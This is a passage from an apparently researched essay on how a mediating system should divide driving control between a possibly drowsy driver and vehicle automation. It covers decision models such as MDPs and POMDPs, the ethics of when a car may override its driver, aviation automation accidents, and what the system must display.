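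The forty minutes on the motorway driver's display come from this kind of check. If the car travels at 110 km/h and the road crew has started work 10 kilometres closer than the map shows, she will have to take over more than five minutes earlier than the display predicted. The automation may also perform poorly inside its domain, for example where low sun hides worn lane markings. Being inside the domain is therefore only indirect evidence that the automation can handle the next bend.

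Sensor confidence is a more direct measure. Software that recognises vehicles and lane markings usually attaches a probability to each result. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, results with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time, which engineers can check against labelled recordings. A mediating system needs the probability that the automation will drive safely until the next transfer, which is harder to validate. To show with 95% confidence that the automation fails less than once in 10,000 such stretches of driving, a carmaker would need about 30,000 stretches without a failure. A software update could make some of that evidence out of date.

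Calibration doesn't help with an object that the software never registers. Suppose an unlit trailer is standing across the lane at night and the camera software classifies it as empty road. The software registers no object to be uncertain about, so the automation's confidence stays high when its fitness is lowest. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, may reveal the error by detecting the trailer, but heavy spray from a lorry could impair both sensors. The driver monitor can also fail without detecting the failure. The EU drowsiness rule requires a constant warning light for failures that the system detects, so an undetected failure wouldn't turn the light on.

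A person watching the road could provide an independent check, but not a very dependable one. In the MEDIATOR second-task simulator experiment, drivers switched off the automation because of a hazard with a probability of about 0.22 when they had no other task and about 0.12 when they did. Some of those hazards may not have required switching it off, so these figures don't show how often drivers failed to intervene when they needed to. The time-to-sleep case lacks even this check.

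MEDIATOR expressed both the driver's and the automation's fitness as the time until each becomes fit or unfit. This makes the two estimates easy to compare, but they may not be equally reliable. For example, the display might show that the driver will stay fit for fifteen minutes and the automation for forty. The automation may still not be the safer choice if the driver's figure is accurate to within five minutes and the automation's depends on a trailer that its camera can't see.

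## The rule that assigns control, and the values built into it

Even with perfect estimates of each driver's fitness, the system needs a rule for choosing who should drive. The rule has to account for two imperfect drivers, uncertain measurements and the risk of the changeover itself. Designers write such rules as formulas, and the numbers they choose can determine whose safety gets the most weight, even if nobody on the team discusses it.

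### Comparing expected harm

The simplest rule picks the option with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose the drowsiness alarm goes off in the motorway car. These invented risks are serious crashes per million stretches of motorway like the one before the roadworks:

- fit driver: 1
- unfit driver: 10
- automation: 4
- transfer of control: 1, on top of the risk of whoever takes over

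If only 27% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier false-alarm example, there is a 27% chance that this driver is unfit. The two options then compare as follows:

> Driver keeps control: 0.27 × 10 + 0.73 × 1 = 3.43
>
> Automation takes over: 4 + 1 = 5

The rule leaves her in control despite the alarm. If *p* is the chance that she is unfit, her risk is 1 + 9*p*, which reaches 5 when *p* is about 44%. Above that break-even point, the automation should take over.

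At the 82% chance that applied to night-shift workers, her risk would be 8.38, so the rule would switch.

The result also depends on the automation's risk figure. If the true risk were 2 instead of 4, the break-even point would fall to 22% and the rule would switch at 27%.

### Planning ahead with a Markov decision process

A single comparison leaves out the second transfer, when the car reaches the roadworks in forty minutes and the driver has to take control back. If that transfer is included, the penalty for switching is 6 and the break-even chance rises to 56%.

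A Markov decision process, or MDP, can take such sequences into account. It has four parts:

- **States** describe the situation, for example that a drowsy driver is steering and the automation is fit.
- **Actions** are what the system can do, such as switching control, sounding an alarm, calling for an emergency stop or doing nothing.
- **Transition probabilities**, T(s, a, s′), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. One of them might be the chance that an alarm rouses a drowsy driver.
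- **Rewards**, R(s, a, s′), score each step, with negative scores for harm.

A policy assigns an action to every state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over time:

> E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here t counts the steps, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An algorithm can find the best policy by giving each state a value V(s), the largest total it can expect from that state onwards:

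> V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. The algorithm starts with arbitrary values and reapplies the equation until the values settle. The policy then selects the action that gives the maximum. Christoph and colleagues point out that such a policy may not transfer control, even when a transfer looks good now, if control would have to go back a few steps later.

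In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action. Unless the state includes recent history, the system cannot distinguish a driver who has nodded off twice in ten minutes from one who has just blinked slowly. Designers therefore determine what evidence the system can consider when they choose the state variables.

Designers can't include every factor in the rule that assigns control. Vermunt (2020), in *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic*, a master's thesis for the MEDIATOR project, calculates that ten factors with three values each would produce 59,049 states. He uses only the automation level, the person's fitness and the automation's fitness, with four values each, which gives 64 states.

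The smaller model loses information. A drowsy driver and one reading her phone might have the same fitness grade, although a request to put the phone down would help only the second. In Vermunt's example, the fitness required of the person falls steadily as the level of automation rises. That is doubtful for level 2 automation, which still needs an attentive driver to supervise it.

### When the system can't see the driver's state

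A basic MDP assumes that the system knows which state it is in, but a mediating system has only an estimate of the driver's fitness. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds O(o | s′, a), the probability of sensor reading o if action a has led to state s′. The system holds a belief b(s), a probability for each state, and updates it after every action and reading:

> b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

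The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The 27% in the example is a belief of this kind. A POMDP's policy assigns an action to each belief instead of to each known state.

This is a reason for the system to gather information before it acts. Christoph and colleagues suggest that it could ask the driver to rate her own fatigue, or give her a small task that tests it. A perfect test would let the system leave her in control if she was fit and switch if she wasn't, for an expected risk of 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 5 = 2.08. That is 1.35 below the risk without a test. If the test distracted her enough to add more than 1.35 to the risk, it would do more harm than good. A real test would sometimes be wrong, so a smaller added risk would be enough to outweigh its benefit.

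### Safety as a limit

Designers can add comfort to the reward. For example, they might give the automation a credit of 2 because the driver can rest while it drives. The rule then compares the driver's 3.43 with the automation's 5 − 2 = 3 and switches to the automation, although the crash risk rises by nearly half, from 3.43 to 5.

A constrained MDP prevents this by keeping a separate account of costs, C, with a budget, B:

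> Maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C ] ≤ B

If the rule limits crash risk to 3.43, the risk of leaving her in control, then no amount of comfort can justify the switch. Comfort can only decide between options within that limit.

Vermunt treats comfort as the reward and safety as the limit. He considers giving unsafe states an enormous penalty instead, but objects that an algorithm might find an unintended way to increase its reward. In his model, any single move into an unsafe state is enough to exceed the limit, and the system calls for an emergency stop only when every other action would exceed it.

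He writes that this approach gives safety guarantees, but the formula limits only the expected cost. With a budget of 1 and a cost of 2 for reaching an unsafe state, an action with a 10% chance of leading there has an expected cost of 0.2 and is allowed. A true guarantee would forbid any action that might lead to an unsafe state. On a motorway that would rule out every action, including an emergency stop, since another vehicle may hit the stationary car. Because the limit has to allow some risk, somebody has to choose how much.

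The type of limit also matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the driver is unfit, so the risk is 5.5 if she keeps driving and still 5 if control switches. A limit that only forbids raising the risk would let her keep driving because she enjoys it, although switching would be safer. A fixed cap of 4 would rule out both options and leave only the emergency stop.

### What MEDIATOR considered and what it built

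In 2019, besides the basic MDP, Christoph and colleagues considered a partially observable version to handle uncertain fitness, a constrained version for safety, a version that keeps several objectives separate, and a hierarchical version that breaks the problem into smaller parts. They hadn't worked out how to combine these versions. A logic-based method from research on aircraft cockpits lets engineers prove that a design has certain safety properties, but they judged it unsuitable because it can't weigh several possible outcomes.

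They also left open how to define safety and comfort and measure them on comparable scales. The comfort credit of 2, which was enough to reverse the decision, depends on how those questions are answered.

Vermunt tested his model in a simulator he built and compared it with a simpler set of rules. He calls the results very promising but presents the work as a proof of concept, since the project was still developing the monitors and the interface. The simulated drivers responded as he had modeled them, so the tests can't show how well the policy would handle real drivers.

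CORDIS doesn't name the model behind the decision logic that the project put into a vehicle. TU Delft's project page, *MEDIATOR*, states that the university's team contributed reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn a policy from experience and usually assume an MDP, but it doesn't identify the model that ran in the final prototype. Neither source establishes whether that model treated safety as a limit, so an outsider can't tell whether the prototype could have accepted more risk in return for comfort.

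### The ethical choices inside the numbers

The example counts every serious crash equally, whoever gets hurt. Suppose each crash injures one person, who is the driver in 90% of crashes when she is steering but only 40% after a switch. A rule that counted only her injuries would compare 3.09 with 2 and give control to the automation, even though the risk to everyone else would rise from 0.34 to 3. A carmaker has a commercial reason to favour its customer, so a regulator would need to know which injuries the rule counts.

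Designers also have to weigh two kinds of error. In the example, taking control from a fit driver raises the risk by 4, from 1 to 5, and leaving an unfit driver in control raises it by 5 compared with switching. Switching therefore breaks even when the chance that the driver is unfit is 4 / (4 + 5) = 44%. This threshold rises to 62% if designers consider it twice as bad for a machine to displace a competent person, and falls to 29% if they instead double the weight of leaving an unfit driver in control. Designers can use crash data to improve the estimates of risk, but not to determine which weighting is right.

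The discount factor, γ, involves a value judgment because it sets how much a later crash counts relative to one now. Vermunt's decision logic works in steps of roughly a couple of seconds. With two-second steps and γ = 0.99, a crash ten minutes away counts about 5% as much as a crash now, and a crash at the roadworks in forty minutes counts for almost nothing. The system could then hand control to the automation while giving almost no weight to whether the driver will be fit to take it back. Vermunt also limits planning to a forecast horizon. For speed, he wants the horizon to be as short as possible without changing the best decision now.

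Giving comfort some weight is reasonable. People accept small risks for convenience whenever they make an unnecessary journey, and drivers might turn off a system that annoyed them by switching control at every tiny change in risk. Vermunt notes that some people dislike frequent changes while others want to drive as little as possible, so he wants the maker or the driver to be able to adjust the comfort setting, even from one trip to the next. But the driver can accept extra risk only for herself. People in other cars get none of the comfort, which is a good reason to limit the risk to them even if she may give up some of her own safety.

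### Other ways to divide decisions

Transfer-of-control strategies are an alternative to an MDP for planning around an unresponsive driver. Paul Scerri and colleagues developed them in the early 2000s for software assistants that rescheduled office meetings. With such a strategy, an assistant plans a sequence of transfers instead of making a single choice. It might ask its user to decide, wait for a set time, postpone the meeting to gain more time, and finally decide by itself.

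According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), such strategies consider decision quality, delays and coordination costs, and later versions cover urgent and interruptible actions. On the motorway, the car could make its offer, slow down to gain time, and take over if the driver still hadn't answered. The car can calculate how long to wait, but that calculation doesn't determine whether her silence gives it permission.

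Learning to defer comes from machine learning. Engineers train a system on past cases to decide which ones to answer itself and which to pass to a person. For each case, training counts one of two losses:

> Machine answers: the machine's error
>
> Person answers: the person's error + the cost of asking

The system learns to pass a case to a person when the person's answer is likely to be enough of an improvement to justify asking. Software that reads X-rays, for instance, could send a radiologist the scans that it often misreads but she usually reads correctly. This works best when the records include both parties' answers and the correct one. In driving, a record of what the driver did doesn't show what the automation would have done. A system trained on rested drivers could also defer to a driver who is half asleep.

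In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) divide a controller's work into preventing collisions and keeping traffic orderly. The air traffic assistant CODA can take over only non-critical tasks from the second group. The controller is always responsible for keeping aircraft separated and resolving conflicts between them.

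Within that boundary, the assistant has three modes. In Manual mode it monitors and informs, in Proactive-Light it recommends an action and waits for confirmation, and in Proactive-Strong it starts an action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The mode depends on traffic, the controller's task load and an estimate of the controller's readiness, both now and in the near future. That estimate may use signals such as brain activity and heart rate.

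In MDP terms, the designers removed certain actions from the automation's list, so it can't take them whatever it estimates about risk or comfort. This protects the controller's authority more firmly than a budget would, but it assumes that the controller remains able to keep aircraft apart. CODA can relieve a tired controller of routine work, but it can't take over from one who can no longer keep aircraft apart. The motorway car must be able to steer when the driver can't, so its designers can't reserve steering for the driver.

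### Whether mediation beats the better party alone

Mediation is worthwhile only if it does better than always relying on the driver or always relying on the automation. The table uses invented figures for serious crashes per million stretches to show when it could. The figures assume that every drowsy driver is unfit and use the detector from the false-alarm example, which catches 90% of drowsy drivers.

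| Who drives | Drivers drowsy 2% of the time | Drivers drowsy 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always the driver | 1.18 | 2.80 |
| Always the automation | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Automation takes over at every alarm | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Automation takes over only above the break-even chance | 1.18 | 2.06 |

Switching at every alarm is worse than having no mediating system for drivers who are seldom drowsy, and the better rule does only as well as the driver alone. Mediation cuts the risk by about a quarter for the other drivers. If the detector caught only 40% of drowsy drivers, the risk would be 2.56 and most of the benefit would disappear. The benefit would shrink further if drivers refused the offer or didn't notice it.

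*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI outperformed people. In nearly all of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so they mostly tested AI advice rather than systems that assign a task to either the person or the AI. The AI systems used are also now several years old.

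Research on adaptive automation is closer to the motorway case, but the evidence is thin. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 articles and concluded that adaptive automation could improve performance, depending on the context and the limits of the design.

The work from 2026 doesn't supply the missing comparison. Veyrié and colleagues describe the benefits they expect from CODA but don't claim that it increases air traffic control capacity. Mirsky and colleagues report that giving people explanations doesn't consistently help them and an AI do better together. Fiorentino and colleagues couldn't make the comparison in MEDIATOR's road trials either, because they had no car that could drive itself unsupervised.

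A simulator study could compare the same sleep-deprived drivers under three conditions: driving alone, riding with the automation always in control, and using the mediating system. The result would apply only to the automation tested. If better automation had a risk of 0.5, compared with 1 for a fit driver, the safest policy would be to let the automation drive wherever it could, and measuring the driver's fitness would matter only for roads the automation couldn't handle.

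## Human autonomy: who may overrule whom

A mediating system may calculate that the automation should drive even though the driver wants to keep control. Christoph and colleagues aimed to put the fittest party in control, but also wanted their system to consider the driver's comfort and preferences. They did not rank these aims, so it remains open whether, and when, the system may overrule a driver who refuses its recommendation.

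A car can also overrule its driver by forcing her to steer, for example when the automation switches itself off because she has stopped paying attention.

### What a driver can lose

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, identify three kinds of human autonomy in driving. The first is making one's own driving decisions, such as when to overtake. The second is using mobility to pursue what one considers a good life. The third is influencing transport policy.

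The first two kinds may require opposite designs. Someone who values choosing her own speed needs a car that lets her do some of the driving, while a blind person gains most from a car that needs no driver. More automation therefore doesn't always reduce human autonomy.

For the third kind, Santoni de Sio and Fossa borrow an example from David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology. Planners asked citizens which route a new road should take, but not whether they needed the road. A carmaker would do something similar if it let drivers adjust how often the car offers to take over but never asked anyone whether the car should be able to take over without consent.

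Their list leaves out skill. After ten years of being driven, a person may still have a button for manual driving but have lost the ability to drive well, and be afraid to press it in heavy rain. Designers therefore need to protect her present choice, the skill she needs to choose later, and her say in the design. An emergency takeover restricts only her present choice, perhaps for seconds. Automation that she happily accepts every day may damage her skill more, even though it never overrules her.

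### The case for human final authority

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, and the cognitive engineer David Woods held that a person must keep final authority over automation. Inagaki rejects this principle as a universal rule but thinks it is reasonable. Computers can fail because of faulty hardware, software errors or bad data. If a computer decides who has control, its operators may have to watch it constantly on top of their other work.

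The principle that people should be able to overrule automation is most persuasive for situations that nobody foresaw. Inagaki (2005) notes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that designers can't anticipate every event in a system's lifetime, so operators have to deal with whatever the designers missed. For example, a driver escaping a wildfire may need to cross a solid line and break the speed limit. If her car physically prevented both, she would have no way to make an exception.

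Formal authority to overrule automation doesn't help a person who can't exercise it. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He decided to land anyway and pushed the controls forward. The autopilot treated his force as a disturbance and adjusted the tail to climb, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. According to Inagaki, the pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but didn't follow the correct procedure to cancel it. An override should therefore work through the movement a person would naturally make under stress.

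William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, objected that people who most need help have the least capacity to ask for it. Inagaki cites a laboratory study in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation when they should have. In another, when workload could rise suddenly, letting the computer start the automation worked better than letting people start it. But in a third, participants managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves. These experiments tested multitasking rather than driving, but they suggest that a person's final say is most valuable when she has time to use it.

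### When there is no time to ask

Inagaki tested the principle on a decision that pilots may have to make in one or two seconds. During take-off, an aircraft reaches a speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilots should stop, and if it fails above V1, they should take off and make an emergency landing. He set out a mathematical model of this choice in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005), with these assumptions:

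- The engine-failure alert may be false.
- The pilot may judge the alert to be true, judge it to be false, or hesitate.
- A hesitating pilot either trusts the alert and treats the engine as failed, or distrusts it and treats the engine as working.
- Mistakes have different costs, depending on whether they lead to an inappropriate take-off, an unnecessary stop or an overrun of the runway.

The model compares the expected loss, L, after an alert sounds, depending on who decides: L(auto) for an automated system, L(trust) for a trustful pilot, and L(distrust) for a distrustful pilot.

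| When the alert sounds | Order of losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | L(distrust) ≤ L(trust) ≤ L(auto) | The pilot |
| Near V1, when a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still react in time | L(distrust) ≤ L(trust); L(auto) varies | It depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when only the automation can react in time | L(distrust) ≤ L(trust); L(auto) varies | It depends on the situation |
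| Almost at V1, when neither can react in time | L(auto) ≤ L(distrust) ≤ L(trust) | The automation |

Inagaki concludes that neither people nor automation should always have authority. The last row gives the strongest argument for giving it to the automation. In that case, it is too late for anyone to begin stopping before V1, so the right decision is to continue whether or not the engine has failed. The automation can continue the takeoff without checking whether the alert is true, while a pilot who believes the alert may try to stop and run off the runway.

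After a drowsiness alarm, by contrast, taking over helps only if the driver really is unfit. Inagaki's result therefore supports automatic action when time is short and the right action is clear, but not taking control from a driver because of an alarm that is usually false.

Better information can sometimes replace machine authority. If the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", the pilot wouldn't have to work out what the alert meant at that speed. In the model, the three losses in the last row then become equal. In a flight simulator, the new messages helped people decide correctly, but some overruns still occurred when the person had full authority. None occurred when the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

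Inagaki and two colleagues also added level 6.5 to the ten-level scale of automation, between level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto an action, and level 7, where the human is told afterward. At level 6.5 the machine announces the action, which reduces surprise, but carries it out without waiting for permission or a veto.

Inagaki compared three responses to a car ahead that brakes suddenly, using simulated drivers who became less vigilant as the automation kept working well. At level 4, the car only told the driver to brake. At level 6, it braked if the driver didn't respond within a set time, and at level 6.5, it braked as it sounded the alert. Level 4 had significantly more accidents than either of the others. This supports automatic braking, but Inagaki reports no difference between levels 6 and 6.5 that would show whether the car should brake without waiting for the driver.

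### Acting together instead of taking turns

Defenders of shared control want neither the driver nor the automation to seize the wheel from the other. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate that concentrates on haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the automation's guidance as a force on the steering wheel or accelerator. The driver can follow the force or push against it without switching the automation off.

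Abbink argues that shared control keeps drivers involved and lets them feel when the automation is reaching its limits. He says trading control works in aviation because pilots have extensive training, strict procedures and usually more time to react. He cites a simulator study in which a sensor failed just before a bend. Drivers using shared control stayed in their lane, but everyone relying on full automation left the road.

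De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that shared control brings small benefits. In one simulator study, shared control reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but it also raised their speed from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h. When the driver steers towards one lane and the automation towards another, they push against each other.

De Winter's most striking evidence concerns emergency steering around a pedestrian. Using results from a simulator experiment, he estimates how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He estimates 10 collisions with the automation in sole control, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The experiment disconnected the steering wheel when the automation had sole control, so drivers couldn't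 spoil a correct manoeuvre or prevent a wrong one. The estimate covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out any crashes the system could cause by swerving for a pedestrian who wasn't there.

Petermeijer proposes that the choice between traded and shared control should depend on how complex the surroundings are. Traded control would suit simple roads where the automation can give plenty of warning, and shared control would suit places where it may fail suddenly. He acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, and that a driver using shared control may hold the wheel without paying attention.

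Shared control can help the drowsy driver on the motorway while she is awake enough to respond to the wheel. Once she falls asleep, she can no longer share control, and the question of who may overrule whom arises again. Abbink himself accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility for it.

### Whose safety justifies an override

Paternalism means restricting someone's choice for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that only preventing harm to others justifies coercing a competent adult. But he allowed a bystander to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and let him choose, unless he is in no state to think clearly.

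A driver who doesn't realise she is falling asleep resembles the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. She wants to get home, so a car that prevents her from crashing serves her own purpose. A driver who knows she is slightly tired and still prefers to drive has made a choice. If only her own safety were at stake, the car should only warn her.

Other people are usually at risk too, but designers can't assume that an override protects them. In the invented crash figures used earlier, when unfit drivers keep control, they suffer 9 injuries per million stretches of motorway and other people suffer 1. If the automation takes over, the drivers suffer 2 and other people suffer 3, so only paternalism could justify the takeover. If other people suffered half of the injuries in both cases, the takeover would reduce theirs from 5 to 2.5, and it would be supported both as a way to protect the driver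 and as a way to protect others.

Protecting others can justify overruling someone even when she knows what she is doing. When two airliners are on course to collide, their collision-avoidance systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Inagaki describes a 2002 collision over southern Germany in which one crew followed the system's advice to descend, while the other was advised to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. By disregarding the system's advice, the second crew also defeated the first crew's attempt to avoid them.

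The same reasoning, taken far enough, could end manual driving. De Winter calls it a moral imperative to give control to automation where feasible, and finds it surprising that the law still allows people to drive. If any reduction in risk to others justified an override, a fit driver would lose control as soon as the automation became slightly safer than she was. But the law already lets competent people impose some risk on each other by driving. A more defensible rule is to overrule a driver only when she exceeds that accepted risk. Whether society should accept less risk as automation improves is a public decision that a carmaker shouldn't make by changing the override threshold.

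### How existing designs divide authority

Designers of cars and aircraft have already answered the question in several ways.

| Design | What the machine does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU speed assistance | Warns the driver or limits engine power at the speed limit | Press the accelerator harder or switch the system off |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes just before a likely collision | In many cars, cancel it by steering or accelerating |
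| Airbus flight-envelope protection | Blocks commands that exceed set flight limits | Fly freely within the limits |
| Boeing flight-envelope protection, as on the 777 | Makes the controls harder to move near the limits | Push through the resistance |
| Original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX | Pushed the nose down, repeatedly if its sensor reading stayed high | Counteract it or cut off the motor that moved the tail |
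| Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters | Pulls the aircraft up if the pilot doesn't respond to a warning | Respond first, and so keep control |

Speeding endangers other people, which is a strong reason for a firm limit. De Winter suggests that regulators could make speeding impossible by enforcing speed assistance. Santoni de Sio and Fossa consider a speed control problematic if drivers can't override it even in an emergency. The European design, compulsory in new cars since 2024, meets their objection because drivers can override it, but it also lets them speed just because they are late. A stricter version could let drivers exceed the limit briefly and then require them to slow down.

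Automatic emergency braking restricts the driver less than one might expect from its force. According to Abbink, the system may wait until a collision is less than 0.8 seconds away, when almost everyone would want it to brake. The braking is brief and protects both the driver and the people ahead.

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether professional pilots should be able to exceed the flight limits set by automation. With a hard limit, which Airbus favors, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull back fully without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling. Boeing's soft limits let a pilot exceed normal limits in an emergency the designers never imagined. A hard limit depends more on correct sensor data, and Airbus aircraft drop some protections when they detect that the data are unreliable. The two makers' aircraft differ in too many other ways for accident records to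 show which approach is safer.

MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows how dangerous a badly designed override can be. It relied on one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In 2018 and 2019, false readings led it to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Before the first crash, Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots could in principle cut it off, but they first had to work out what was happening while other alarms sounded. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and can't push the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

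Ground-collision avoidance is an example of a more acceptable way to intervene. As Inagaki describes it, the system first warns the pilot to pull up, then takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre only if the pilot doesn't respond. American F-16s have carried such a system since 2014, and it has saved a pilot who had lost consciousness.

A machine can also act without an order and still serve the person's intention. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning by pulling up with maximum thrust. They had forgotten to retract the speed brakes, wing panels that slow the aircraft, and they hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the aircraft should have retracted the speed brakes automatically, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting them extended at maximum thrust.

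### Preference, negotiation and intervention

The right amount of machine authority therefore depends on how urgent the danger is. For a design project within MEDIATOR, Shan (2021) interviewed 24 people and, in *Human-Machine Interaction Design for Negotiation in Highly Automated Vehicles*, proposed two styles of negotiation for handling disagreements before they become emergencies. If only comfort is at stake, the car uses a friendly voice, explains the benefit of switching and asks once. If safety is at stake, it uses a commanding voice, gives a short reason and asks twice. The gear selector also resists when the driver chooses a level of automation that the system doesn't recommend, much like Boeing's soft limits.

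Most participants wanted to make the final decision themselves, and some compared themselves and the car to a rider and a horse. But when Shan described dangerous situations, they put safety before their own preference and accepted a commanding car. They were mostly in their twenties, with little driving experience. The danger was also a given in the scenarios, whereas a driver who feels awake at two in the morning may disagree with the car about whether there is any danger.

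Elmer van Grondelle, who led the relevant part of MEDIATOR, objected that a strong recommendation should reflect autonomy, safety and comfort together. Shan answered that people's need for autonomy varies too much between situations to measure easily, and kept safety as the criterion for strong recommendations. Her rule also helps keep the car's commanding voice effective, because drivers would learn to ignore it if the car also used it to promote comfort.

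Shan also proposes rewards, such as parking discounts, for drivers who follow recommendations. A discount gives drivers a reason to switch that is unrelated to whether the person or the automation drives better. To get cheaper parking, a driver might hand control to automation that is less safe than she is.

These arguments and cases support three levels of requirement. When nothing is urgent, the system should follow the driver's preference. It may make an offer once, and should repeat it only if conditions change.

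When risk rises, the system should negotiate with the driver by giving its reason, repeating the request and offering a choice that doesn't involve the automation, such as stopping at the next services. It may also slow the car to gain time. A driver who distrusts the automation can then respond to the danger without having to hand over control.

In an emergency, the system may intervene without consent if its design meets these conditions:

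- Harm is imminent, and waiting for an answer would remove the chance to prevent it.
- The intervention lowers the expected harm to everyone, including people outside the car.
- Independent sensors agree about the danger.
- The car announces the action no later than it begins.
- It does no more than the danger requires, and stops when the danger has passed.
- The driver can cancel it with a natural and deliberate movement, and it doesn't restart without new evidence.

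Emergency braking can meet all of these. A takeover from a sleeping driver fits less well, since she can't cancel it and the danger lasts as long as she sleeps. The car should use its temporary authority only to reach a safe place and stop there, or to wake her and ask again, not to drive her home.

Inagaki suggests that an operator's prior approval can also permit a machine to take life-saving action. The driver could give this approval in the morning, when she is alert. But someone who borrows her car has approved nothing. Prior approval can justify protecting the driver from herself, but the safety of other road users shouldn't depend on her choice, so protecting them requires a rule that applies to every driver.

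Reversibility also requires a way to correct mistakes. If the camera misreads a driver's eyes, MEDIATOR's fitness check could continue to block her from taking back control even though she is wide awake. She needs a way to challenge the reading, and the car should at least stop safely if she asks to end the journey.

### Refusing, handing over and staying in practice

A fit driver should be able to refuse automation without giving a reason. Santoni de Sio and Fossa mention people who enjoy driving, distrust the technology or worry about privacy. The right to refuse doesn't include a right to endanger others, but even a driver who is too tired to continue can refuse the automation and stop instead.

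A tired driver should also be able to hand over control whenever the automation can manage the road. Some attempts to keep drivers alert could undermine this. Inagaki imagines a lane-keeping system that notices a driver contributing little to the steering and tries to return the task to her to restore her attention. At level 5, the system asks whether she would like to drive. At level 6, it announces that she will have control in a few seconds unless she objects. But she may be contributing little because she is drowsy, and if she has fallen asleep and doesn't object, the level 6 system would put her in charge of the steering. Designers should never treat silence as consent to drive. If the driver doesn't respond and the automation can't continue, the car has to stop.

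Preserving skill may require some manual driving that the driver wouldn't choose. The evidence that automation erodes skill is weaker than the frequency of the claim suggests. De Winter and colleagues cite a study that found better manual control among short-haul pilots, who land more often, than among long-haul pilots, but the two groups flew different aircraft. In a 1958 experiment, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years without practice performed worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. That is reassuring for someone planning a drive, but a driver who has to take over within seconds would not have time to recover.

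Airline pilots deliberately practise manual flying, and in 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked airlines to permit and encourage it when conditions allow. A car could similarly prompt its driver to take over on a quiet road in daylight, when she is rested. If automation halved the crash risk of manual driving, driving one stretch in ten by hand would raise the average risk by 10%. Compulsory practice would have to prevent more harm in later takeovers than this increase causes, and no study cited in the debate shows that it would.

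Any requirement to practise driving should apply only where the person may later have to drive. A blind passenger in a car that never requires a human driver has no driving skill to preserve, and compulsory practice would deny her the mobility that automation had given her. For other drivers, a simulator or an occasional lesson might preserve the skill with less risk to everyone else.

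## Transparency: what the system must tell, when and to whom

A driver who doesn't know what the system is doing can't sensibly refuse a proposed change of control or challenge the system when it wrongly infers from her eyelids that she is drowsy. She needs to know who is in control, how long that will last, why the system proposes a change and with what confidence. She needs each piece of information for a different purpose and by a different time, and all of them take attention away from the road.

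### Who is in control

The car has to show at all times whether the driver or the automation is steering, not only when control changes. A driver who knows that she is steering keeps her hands on the wheel, but the information comes too late if she has already let go.

Mode confusion has probably killed people in aircraft. In 1992 an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain, and 87 people died. One likely explanation is that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same entry as 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. The display looked much the same in both modes. Airbus later changed it to show the descent rate with all four digits.

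Carmakers can try to prevent mode confusion by explaining the automation's mode or by telling drivers only which tasks are theirs. *Guidelines safe HMI design* (van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues, 2023), the MEDIATOR project's final report on its interface, describes an experiment that favoured explaining the mode. Sixteen people thought aloud while looking at two designs, one that used faces and colours to show how reliable the automation was and one that used icons to show what the driver should be doing. Participants understood the display of the automation's status better. Telling drivers their tasks seems more direct, because nobody needs to understand levels of automation to follow an instruction to watch the road, but some of the task icons made sense only to people who already knew something about automated cars.

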